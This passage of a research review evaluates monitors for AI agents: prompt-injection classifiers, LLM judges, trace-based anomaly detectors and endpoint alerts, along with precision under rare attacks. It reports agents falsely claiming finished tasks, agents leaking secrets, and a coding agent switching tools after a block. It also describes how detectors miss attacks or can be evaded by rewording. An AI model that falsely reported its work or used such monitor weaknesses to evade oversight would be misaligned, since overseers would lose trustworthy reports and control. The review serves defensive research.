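| Rule for an alert | Successful attacks caught | Completed harmless runs flagged |
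|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard flags | 57% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck flags | 84% | 9.7% |
| Either flags | 90% | 10.6% |
| Both flag | 51% | 0.6% |

Requiring both monitors to agree removes nearly all false alarms but misses about half the attacks. PromptGuard is a poor first layer for this purpose because it misses 43% of attacks by itself. Agent-Sentry avoids some of this loss because its classifier can block a call without the judge's agreement. But an attack that the classifier wrongly allows never reaches the judge.

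### Comparing cost and accuracy

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared how well lightweight detectors and language-model judges catch false success, where an agent reports that it has finished a task but has not. For example, an airline agent might say it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. The main dataset had 9,876 customer-service traces from eight model families, including 616 false successes.

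The fast detector counts words and word pairs in a trace and passes the counts to a set of decision trees. It took 1.19 milliseconds per trace, compared with about 4,000 for a judge. At those speeds, the detector could score all 100,000 sessions in the earlier example in two minutes. The judge would need 111 hours of processing for all of them, but only about 5.7 hours for the 5,085 that the detector flagged. Other judges, such as Agent-Sentry's at 1.2 seconds per call, are faster but still hundreds of times slower than this detector.

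When each method flagged the 10% of traces it ranked most suspicious, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The detector's precision was 50%, and the judge's was 58%.

Those figures are not directly comparable, because the two methods were tested on different sets of traces. The published rates imply that about 7% of the detector's traces were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. At the judge's rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of traces would catch only about a fifth of the false successes. With the detector's mix of traces, the judge's recall would be roughly 16%, still far below the detector's. The judge's precision was higher mostly because false successes were more common in its test set.

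AUROC does not depend on this mix. The detector scored 0.825 on tasks absent from its training data, while no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Advani found that judges tended to accept confident statements that the work was complete.

The study covers agent failures rather than intrusions. Its judges had to decide whether an agent had finished its task, while AlignmentCheck's judge decides whether an action fits the user's request. The second judgement may be easier for language models, given AlignmentCheck's high AUROC on AgentDojo in Abbasi and colleagues' test. The lightweight detector was also trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the failure it had to detect, and few organisations are likely to have that many recorded hijacks of their own agents.

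## Do test results hold for new tools and new settings?

Most of the results so far come from tests whose traces closely resemble the ones used to build the detector. An organisation's own agents may have different tools, tasks and language models. Abbasi and colleagues audited the eleven works they had found to see how often researchers test for such differences. These works include TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, SKYNET, TrajAD, Agent-Sentry and LlamaFirewall.

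In test sets that contained both harmless and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. Six evaluations included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The other five included only a partial one. Trajectory Guard, for example, was tested on two outside collections, but neither contained harmless traces. The group then ran the missing tests, mostly on simple detectors of its own.

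### Random and task-separated splits

Researchers usually split a dataset into one part for training the detector and another for testing it. If they split it at random, sessions of the same task end up in both parts. Suppose most sessions of an alarm-setting task contain attacks. A detector could learn to flag any session that uses the alarm tool, and it would do well on the alarm sessions in the test part without learning anything about attacks.

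Zavrak measured this effect on RAS-Eval, using the detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. The table compares the detector's AUROC on a random split with its AUROC on a split where no task appears in both the training and test sets.

| What the detector reads | Random split | Task-separated split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, argument fingerprints and response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 |
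| Embeddings of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The first version loses far more, probably because a list of tools identifies a task better than it identifies an attack. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, which leaves about 16 in each test set. The figures are averages over three splits.

Network intrusion detection has a similar problem. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), attack recall was up to 14 percentage points higher with random splits than with splits that kept each recording of network traffic entirely in either the training or the test data.

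Separating tasks between training and test data helps only if different tasks use different tools. In AgentDrift, the benchmark of synthetic traces, all tasks in a domain such as email or banking share one set of tools. Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change when they switched to a task-separated split there. A detector that used only tool counts had an AUROC of 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the original split.

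*DriftNet* (2026), a small neural network from the two researchers who built AgentDrift, had an F1 of 0.983 on the task-separated split and flagged only 6 of 204 hard negatives. The developers got similar results with 20 different training settings, so the score didn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. But every tool in the test also appeared in the training data, so the score doesn't show how DriftNet would handle a new one.

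### Tool coverage

Abbasi and colleagues propose reporting a simple number for this, called tool coverage:

κ = (test calls whose tool appears in the harmless training traces) / (all test calls)

Suppose a detector was trained on a mail agent that could search, read and send mail, and the company then adds a calendar tool. If 50 of the next 200 calls go to the calendar tool, coverage (the share of calls to tools seen in training) is 150/200, or 75%.

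To measure the effect of lower coverage, the group hid the names of randomly chosen tools in AgentDrift's test traces and left everything else unchanged. It compared three kinds of detector:

- a behaviour-only regression, which uses ten features such as the length of the trace and the share of calls that write or send something
- a combined regression, which adds a count of how often the agent called each tool
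- a sequence model, which is a small recurrent network that reads the tools in order and also receives the ten features

Each detector kept the threshold that had flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data.

| Detector | AUROC at full coverage | AUROC at zero coverage | False positives at full coverage | False positives at zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
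| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence model is the best of the three detectors at full coverage and the worst at zero coverage, where the detector that doesn't use tool names is the best. The order changes somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the ranking can change even when an agent keeps some of its old tools. A company that chose its detector from the full-coverage results could end up with the wrong one after a large update to its agents.

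### Inputs that training never reached

The combined regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score in logits, the logarithm of the estimated odds of an attack. The software first rescales every tool count so that its average over the training traces is zero. Tool counts therefore add nothing to the score of an average training trace.

If a trace contains no known tools, all its tool counts are zero, which is unusual for a training trace. After rescaling, these zeros add the same constant to the score of every such trace. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole domains, the constant was between 1.65 and 1.90 logits, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. Harmless traces get the same increase as attacks, so many harmless traces cross the threshold.

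A constant cannot change the order of the traces, so only the behavioural features can now rank them. The AUROC is lower because the regression fitted the weights of those features together with the weights of the tool counts. On their own, they rank traces less well than weights fitted on behaviour alone.

The sequence model represents each tool as a learned list of 32 numbers. It has one more list for unknown tools, but no training trace contains an unknown tool, so the model never learns useful values for it. When a whole domain was held out of training, the tool part of the model added an average of 6.5 logits more to the scores of harmless traces from that domain than to the scores of harmless training traces. On the ordinary test set, the difference was 0.5 logits.

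To train the model to handle missing inputs, the group used dropout, a standard machine-learning technique, replacing each tool with the "unknown" entry 20% of the time. At zero coverage, the sequence model's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. At full coverage, its AUROC was 0.943, no lower than without dropout.

Dropout only partly solves the problem. In a harder test, the group trained the detectors on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested them on the fifth, which shares no tools with the other four. The sequence model's AUROC was between 0.639 and 0.736 without dropout and between 0.747 and 0.870 with it. The behaviour-only regression still did slightly better in all five domains.

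These reversals may also be less common outside AgentDrift, whose domains share no tools. When the group held out one of AgentDojo's four task suites at a time, the combined regression did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour-only version.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A detector can rank traces well in a new setting and still flag harmless ones. Suppose two harmless traces score 1 and 2, two attacks score 5 and 6, and the detector flags any score of 4 or more. In a new domain, every score is 3 points higher. The attacks still score above the harmless traces, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector now flags all four traces.

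Abbasi and colleagues found this problem even in a detector with no untrained inputs. They rebuilt DriftNet because its developers had not released the code. Their version turns the text of each step, including the tool's name, into an embedding, so it has no special entry for unknown tools. Its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959 when they held out whole domains.

The detector's threshold did much worse. The detector flagged 0.1% of harmless traces on the ordinary test set, but 4.6% in the medical domain, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in web browsing. In email and banking, it instead flagged too little. Recall fell to 62% and 34.5%, well below the 80% that the threshold was meant to achieve.

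Whether the threshold produces too many alerts or too few can depend on chance. The group trained the original sequence model three times from different random starting points. The threshold failed in every held-out domain for all three copies, but the direction of the error varied from copy to copy. A team therefore can't correct for the problem in advance by raising or lowering the threshold.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

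In the hardest test, the group trained detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and ran them on 2,686 recorded traces from another, AgentDojo. Of these traces, 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were harmless. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%.

A poor result in such a test could simply mean that a detector's features are too weak for AgentDojo. The group therefore also trained each detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested it on others. The table gives the AUROC for both tests. The last detector in the table counts words and word pairs in the full text of the trace and gives less weight to common ones.

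| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined regression | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings (DriftNet's design) | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. At its original threshold, the combined regression flagged 22.4% of harmless traces and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so an alert from it would not help distinguish the two.

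Unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the drop on AgentDojo. The embedding and word-count detectors both kept AUROCs above 0.9 when the group held out entire AgentDrift domains, where coverage was zero, yet they also fell to chance on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks differ in how their developers wrote the attacks, produced the traces and defined a successful hijack. These all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

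The results within AgentDojo also depend on the attackers' goals having appeared in training. When tested on goals absent from training, the first three detectors in the table had AUROCs of only 0.645 to 0.719.

AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 when running on Llama 3.3 70B, as reported earlier, and 0.934 when running on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The judge's false-positive rate was much less stable. The released decision rule flags a trace if any step looks misaligned. Under that rule, the Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless traces in AgentDojo but 31.3% in AgentDrift. More than a quarter of the harmless AgentDrift traces in this test were hard negatives, which may explain part of the difference. A company that measured the judge only on AgentDojo might therefore expect far fewer false alarms than it would get on sessions like those in AgentDrift.

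### Clues left by the datasets

Detectors that do very well on one benchmark and fail on the next may be learning clues to how the dataset was made. Abbasi and colleagues looked for such clues in both benchmarks.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of AgentDrift's traces, following separate instructions for each category. The categories therefore differ in wording that has nothing to do with hijacking. For example, the string "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training traces and in 5% of attacked ones. The word-count detector used many small clues of this kind and had an AUROC of 0.999.

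*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) documents several clues in its own data. About 29% of the observations with planted instructions name an address at the same fictitious company, and 75% of hard negatives mention the sum of $5,000. Each trace also has an invented user, employer and contacts, and in four of the five domains most of these sets appear in only one category. The researchers predicted each test trace's category by looking up where its set usually appeared in the training data. This lookup used none of the agent's actions, yet it correctly classified 86.1% of test traces as attacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not attacked".

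Pinjari and Saint-Germain still argued that surface features cannot solve the benchmark, because a regression with six such features had an AUROC of only 0.734. But this test rules out only those six, and the word-count detector shows that others are enough. The two researchers recommend hiding names, addresses and sums of money during tests. That would stop the lookup but would probably not fix the wider problem. When Abbasi and colleagues removed names or digits, the word-count detector's AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

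Five fixed strings from AgentDojo's attacks occur in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The same strings occur in 94.7% of traces in which the attack failed. The rule therefore detects the benchmark's attacks, but not whether the agent obeyed them. An attacker who used different wording would evade it.

AlignmentCheck, which doesn't read the planted text, was somewhat better at this distinction. The Llama version flagged 21% of the failed attacks and the Claude version flagged 6%, compared with 31% for the word-count detector trained within AgentDojo.

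Clues like these can remain even when no recording appears in both the training and test data. With the data split this way in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, a detector that could read timestamps still caught more than 99% of attacks. Across the whole dataset, the date was a clue to whether traffic was an attack.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied the same problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts rather than hijacked traces. Fomin trained probes on language models' activations, using 18 datasets with 105,000 samples in total. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test samples come from the same datasets. The AUROC was 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

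Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a prompt's dataset often determines its label. A separate classifier identified a sample's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so the single-class datasets don't fully account for it. Standard remedies such as reweighting the samples did not close the gap.

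Fomin's probes lost some accuracy on new datasets but remained far better than chance, unlike the trace detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. One likely reason is that he trained the probes on many datasets at once, while AgentDrift is a single synthetic dataset.

### A different model behind the agent

An agent's owner can keep the same tools and replace the language model that chooses among them. The evidence on how this affects a detector is mixed.

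In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models. Half contained a simulated backdoor, created by adding malicious examples to the agent's context or by tampering with its tools. For each model, he trained a set of decision trees on 51 features, including the timing of steps, the order of actions and the size of inputs and outputs. These detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on new traces from the same model and 49.2% on traces from the other five.

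Half of the test traces were harmless, so a detector that flagged everything, or nothing, would score 50%. The 49.2% could come from a threshold in the wrong place, from a loss of the ability to rank harmful traces above harmless ones, or from both. The timing features varied most between models, but each model also ran on its provider's own servers, so some of that variation may come from server speed or network delay.

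Training on traces from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the model's name as a feature raised it to 90.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having examples from every model. This helps a company that can train on traces from every model it runs, but not one that switches to a new model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *OpenClawBench*. They trained Gemma 3 12B to recognise faults in an agent's process, such as carrying on after an error or writing to an outside file too early. Their 31,264 traces also came from agents running on six models. The trained detector had an F1 of 0.729, about 0.30 higher than GPT-5.4 without such training. It kept its advantage when the group left all traces from one of the six models out of the training data.

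That detector uses the text of a trace rather than its timing, which may make it less sensitive to a change of model. The comparison is rough, though, because the study covers process faults rather than attacks, and all its traces come from one agent framework and one set of tasks.

Zavrak also checked whether tool names, argument fingerprints and response lengths could reveal which model had produced a harmless RAS-Eval session. A classifier trained to pick out one model had an AUROC of 0.41, no better than guessing. These features include no timings, so the result is consistent with timing being a large part of Sanna's problem. The check did not cover the text of arguments and responses.

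The mix of models does not seem to explain the failure on AgentDojo. One version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked traces there, so Abbasi and colleagues reweighted those traces to match the mix of models in the harmless ones. The combined regression's AUROC was still only 0.486.

### Designing a better test

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for anyone who evaluates a detector of this kind:

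1. Report precision at stated, low attack rates as well as AUROC. At a 2% rate, their combined regression raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.
2. Describe the harmless traces in the test, and give separate false-positive rates for ordinary traces and hard negatives.
3. Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Fix the threshold before looking at the test data, and use dropout if the detector relies on tool names.
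5. Include a simple word-count detector to show how much the wording alone gives away, and alter any cue that an attacker can control. The length of what a tool returns is one such cue.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train the detector within that benchmark for comparison, and state how failed attacks are labelled.
7. Test judges that need no training in the same way, using the decision rule they come with.

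The sixth recommendation reflects how much labeling affects test results. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the AgentDojo test as harmless traces raised the sequence model's AUROC from 0.513 to 0.645. The increase came from the model giving the failed attacks lower scores than ordinary harmless runs, not from any improvement in detecting hijacks.

The evidence behind the list is still limited. The study is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. It covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with only 392 harmless AgentDojo traces. The group completed its plan for that comparison after seeing the results, and only its tests of AlignmentCheck followed a plan fixed in advance. The group did not run TraceAegis, SKYNET or the other trained detectors in its audit. Those may hold up better than the simple detectors it built, but their published evaluations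 don't show whether they do.

For a company choosing a detector, the most useful test data are recent traces from its own agents. Even if the traces are unlabelled, the company can count how many alerts a threshold would raise each day, but it also needs examples of hijacks to measure recall.

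## Why are most alerts false when attacks are rare?

Attacks are probably much rarer in a company's own traces than in the published test sets. Even a small false-positive rate then produces more false alerts than true ones, because almost every session is harmless.

### The precision formula

Suppose an organisation runs N sessions and attackers hijack a share π of them, the prevalence. A detector with recall R flags πN × R of the hijacked sessions. With a false-positive rate of F, it also flags (1 − π)N × F of the harmless ones. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

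precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

SKYNET had a precision of 99.3% in a test where most workflows were anomalous. The table applies its recall of 89.36% and false-positive rate of 0.89% to 100,000 workflows where attacks are rarer.

| Attacked workflows | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,936 | 801 | 91.8% |
| 1,000 | 894 | 881 | 50.4% |
| 100 | 89 | 889 | 9.1% |
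| 10 | 9 | 890 | 1.0% |

When the number of attacks falls from 100 to ten, the share of alerts that are false rises from about 91% to 99%. The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all the workflows are harmless in both cases.

Dividing true alerts by false ones gives another useful form:

true alerts / false alerts = π / (1 − π) × R / F

For SKYNET, R/F is about 100, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100. If one workflow in 1,000 is hijacked, an alert raises the odds from about 1:1,000 to about 1:10, so the alert is still probably false.

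Better recall would help very little. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision from 9.1% to only 10.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 16.7%. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one harmless workflow in 1,100. If attackers hijacked only ten of the 100,000 workflows, the limit would be about one in 11,000.

Showing that a detector meets such a limit also takes a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless traces, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Testing for a limit of one in 11,000 would therefore take about 34,000 harmless traces, even with no false alarms, and SKYNET's test had only 562. SKYNET's false-positive rate is uncertain enough that its precision with 100 attacks in 100,000 workflows could be anywhere from 4% to 23%, even if its recall were known exactly.

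These prevalences are illustrative. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small share of real sessions, but say the exact share is unknown. The formula also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in use, but new tools can change them.

An organisation can raise the prevalence of attacks among the workflows it scores by leaving out those that attackers can't reach. Suppose all 100 hijacks begin with text from outsiders, and only 20,000 workflows read it. Scoring only those workflows would cut the false alerts from 889 to 177 and raise precision to 34%. The gain would be smaller if harmless workflows that read outside text look more like attacks than other harmless workflows do.

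### Axelsson's base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the argument with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People often overestimate that chance because they overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

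He then imagined a small network with a few dozen users. Each day it produces a million audit records and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| False-positive rate per record | Recall | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
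| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its recall does. He doubted that even detectors with rules set in advance could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions. He acknowledged that his figure for how common intrusions are was subjective, and he called for measurements.

The rarity of attacks is also the main reason that a workflow that raises no alarm almost certainly contains no attack. It also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of a detector. With 100 attacks in 100,000 workflows, SKYNET would classify 99.1% of workflows correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time.

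### Agent detectors at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues calculated what their detectors' results on the synthetic benchmark AgentDrift would mean if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions. The table shows three of the detectors from the tests of new tools, each using the threshold it learned in training.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
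|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |

The combined regression has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In 1,000 sessions, it catches about 15 of the 20 that are hijacked and flags about 188 of the 980 that are harmless. If only 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one.

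The sequence model's AUROC is only slightly higher, yet its precision is three times as high. AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless sessions. When attacks are rare, only thresholds with very few false positives are useful, and two detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly at those thresholds.

The word-count and step-embedding detectors flagged almost no harmless AgentDrift traces, but mostly because of the dataset's unintended clues.

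### The mix of harmless sessions

Precision also depends on how many harmless sessions resemble attacks. The combined regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues calculated its precision for three mixes of these two groups, keeping the attack rate at 2%.

| Harmless traces | False-positive rate | Precision |
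|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Going from the first row to the last reduces precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. Two companies could therefore use the same detector, face the same share of attacks and get very different proportions of false alerts. A mail agent at a law firm may send contracts to new addresses every day, whereas one that summarises newsletters rarely has a reason to.

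The precision figures above leave out traces in which an attack failed, and the regression flagged 21.8% of those. A security team may well want to know about a failed attack, but it would be wrong to treat it as a hijack.

### AlignmentCheck at the same attack rate

AlignmentCheck, the LLM judge, has the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two language models, using its released decision rule.

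| Benchmark | Model | Hijacked traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

All four versions catch most hijacks, so the differences in precision come almost entirely from the false-positive rates. The highest precision, 32%, has a wide 95% confidence interval (20% to 59%), partly because the test had few harmless AgentDojo traces. The researchers had predicted that the upper bound would stay below 50% on both benchmarks, which held for Llama but not for Claude on AgentDojo.

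Small technical choices also matter when attacks are rare, such as how to count a judge's answer that the software can't read. The released rule flags the step. Claude refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo traces, and each refusal counted as a flag. Excluding the refusals would lower Claude's false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

If attacks were rarer, even the best version would raise mostly false alerts. At its AgentDojo rates, the Claude version would have a precision of about 2% if attackers hijacked one session in 1,000.

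### StepShield's judge

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) projected a more encouraging precision of about 60% for the best monitor they tested, if 8.1% of sessions went wrong. That monitor, a judge running on GPT-4.1-mini, had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. They tested the monitors on coding agents that go beyond their authorised task, for example by stealing data, gaining extra access or deleting files.

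The table extends that projection to lower prevalences. It includes a monitor with 847 fixed text patterns and a hybrid that uses the patterns first and passes uncertain steps to the judge.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
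| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

The 8.1% is the share of traces in the group's larger dataset that contain a violation (639 of 7,935). Felicia and colleagues call this rate realistic, and even conservative, because other benchmarks report much higher failure rates. But those benchmarks put agents in scenarios designed to test them, so their failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

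The judge was also tested on only 216 traces, 108 with a violation and 108 clean. It raised six false alarms on the clean traces, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate between about 3% and 12%. At a prevalence of 8.1%, precision could therefore be anywhere between 42% and 76%.

An alert from the text patterns is very weak evidence of a violation, since it raises the probability only from 8.1% to 8.9%. The hybrid does little better because the patterns can raise an alert without the judge's agreement.

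Precision per session can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. More than three-quarters of the pattern monitor's alerts came before anything had gone wrong, but an alert still counted as a correct detection if the same session later contained a violation. Of the violations it detected, only 23% had an alert within three steps after the violation began, no better than choosing a step at random. The figure for the judge was 89%.

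### False alarms per call and per session

If a detector flags a share f of harmless calls independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per call | 5 calls | 23 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 21% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 9.5% |

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) compared this calculation with real flags. In the experiment, an agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator has told it not to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's replies or tool calls, a linear probe reads the model's activations and estimates whether the secret is about to leak.

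Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control sessions, most of which had a second agent that never asked for the secret. In the main test, with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. The probe also flagged 5.5% of calls in sessions where the agent never gave in.

Those sessions had a median of 23 calls, so if each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of sessions would have at least one flag. The actual share was 59%, because flags tended to cluster in the same sessions. Clustering means fewer interrupted sessions if any flag stops the agent, but it doesn't reduce the work if a person reviews every flagged call.

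In the same experiment, leaks were much rarer among calls than among sessions. They occurred in 38 of the 89 sessions in which the second agent asked for the secret (43%), but in only 38 of 1,825 calls (2%). Because so few calls contained leaks, only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks.

Raghav also tried a stricter threshold to interrupt fewer sessions. It interrupted about 5% of the sessions without a leak but caught only 26% of the sessions with one. These figures are optimistic because he chose the threshold using the test sessions. A threshold chosen using the training sessions interrupted 29% of the test sessions without a leak.

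Leaks would also be much rarer in ordinary use. If one session in 1,000 contained a leak and the stricter threshold kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would interrupt about 190 harmless sessions for every leak it caught. Raghav tried requiring a second detector to agree before stopping the agent, but the best pair caught nine of the 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught ten. The second detector used the same input and missed most leaks at such a strict setting.

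### Formal rules and harmless violations

Harmless runs can break a formal rule, even though the rule defines exactly what counts as a violation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of five general rules on recorded agent runs. The rules are written in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "an approval must come before this action". They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in the AgentDojo collection and 71.8% of the attack chains in the STAC collection. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

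If 100 of 100,000 sessions were attacks, the AgentDojo recall and this false-positive rate would give 70 true alerts and about 29,300 false ones. Precision would be 0.24%, far lower than for SKYNET.

Much of the problem is that the recorded traces seldom include approvals or times, so most detections came from recognising risky types of action. Without a record of approval, a monitor cannot distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one. In a comparison benchmark where a user was present to confirm actions, more than half of the traces contained approvals. Better records might lower the false-positive rate, but the study did not establish by how much.

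*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.3% result and measures a similar problem in checks on database changes. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and prepares to publish it, but another program adds an audit note first. The dataset's version number changes, but the dataset is still safe to publish.

A check that blocks any action after a version change would stop the agent, while a more specific check would test only whether the dataset is still valid and authorised for release. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the actions and the specific check blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe action in the cases its designers had planned for.

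But the specific check failed on all five additional kinds of hazard that its conditions did not mention, such as an approval expiring after the agent had read it. The version check stopped three of them. Zheng and colleagues got rid of the false alarms by writing down exactly what makes an action safe, but an unsafe action could pass if it violated only a condition they had left out.

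## What do false alarms cost in production?

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert triggers. An analyst may spend ten minutes reading a trace, an agent may have to retry a blocked command, or an automatic response may disconnect a working server.

False alarms in production come from two kinds of tools. Detectors built for agents flag harmless sessions as hijacked. Older endpoint tools, which monitor programs on laptops and servers for signs of an intruder, raise alarms when a coding agent does ordinary work. Most published false-alarm counts from real companies are for the older tools.

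### Endpoint alarms about coding agents

Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' security teams. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) related to AI. Fishbein (2026) reports in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* that these alerts rose 685%, or almost eightfold, between February and June 2026. She also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months but doesn't reconcile the two figures. The counts in the table are calculated from her percentages.

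| Category | Intezer's definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Attack | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 |

Fishbein found no compromise caused by a customer's own agent. The attacks she describes as real were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. However, Intezer could only sort alerts that its customers' tools had raised, so its data would not include a hijack that triggered no rule.

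A few rules caused many of the false alarms. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off ransomware alarms at several customers. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" verdicts, because a developer's coding agent was using the Windows program Expand.exe to set up its working environment. The overall percentages could therefore differ considerably for another set of customers.

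Analysts never read most of these alerts. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of them automatically, escalated 5.4% to a person and marked the rest for follow-up. Analysts at a company without such a system would have more alerts to read, a point Intezer also uses to sell its product.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines. Sophos, which sells endpoint protection, counted the machines on which an agent's activity had triggered a blocking rule. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of these hits. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to install Python from its official site using a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. When Sophos blocked that, Codex switched to another tool that intruders misuse. Sophos gives no totals, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

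*Fake AI, real malware* reports 86 AI-tagged cases from a year of Sophos casework. Reviewers confirmed 34 as attacks, found 25 were harmless developer tools, and judged that the other 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Attacks made up 40% of these cases, compared with 0.02% of Intezer's alerts, probably in large part because an analyst had already judged each Sophos case worth opening. Nearly all the Sophos attacks involved fake versions of AI products, so neither dataset gives a precision for detecting hijacked agents.

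### Behavioural twins

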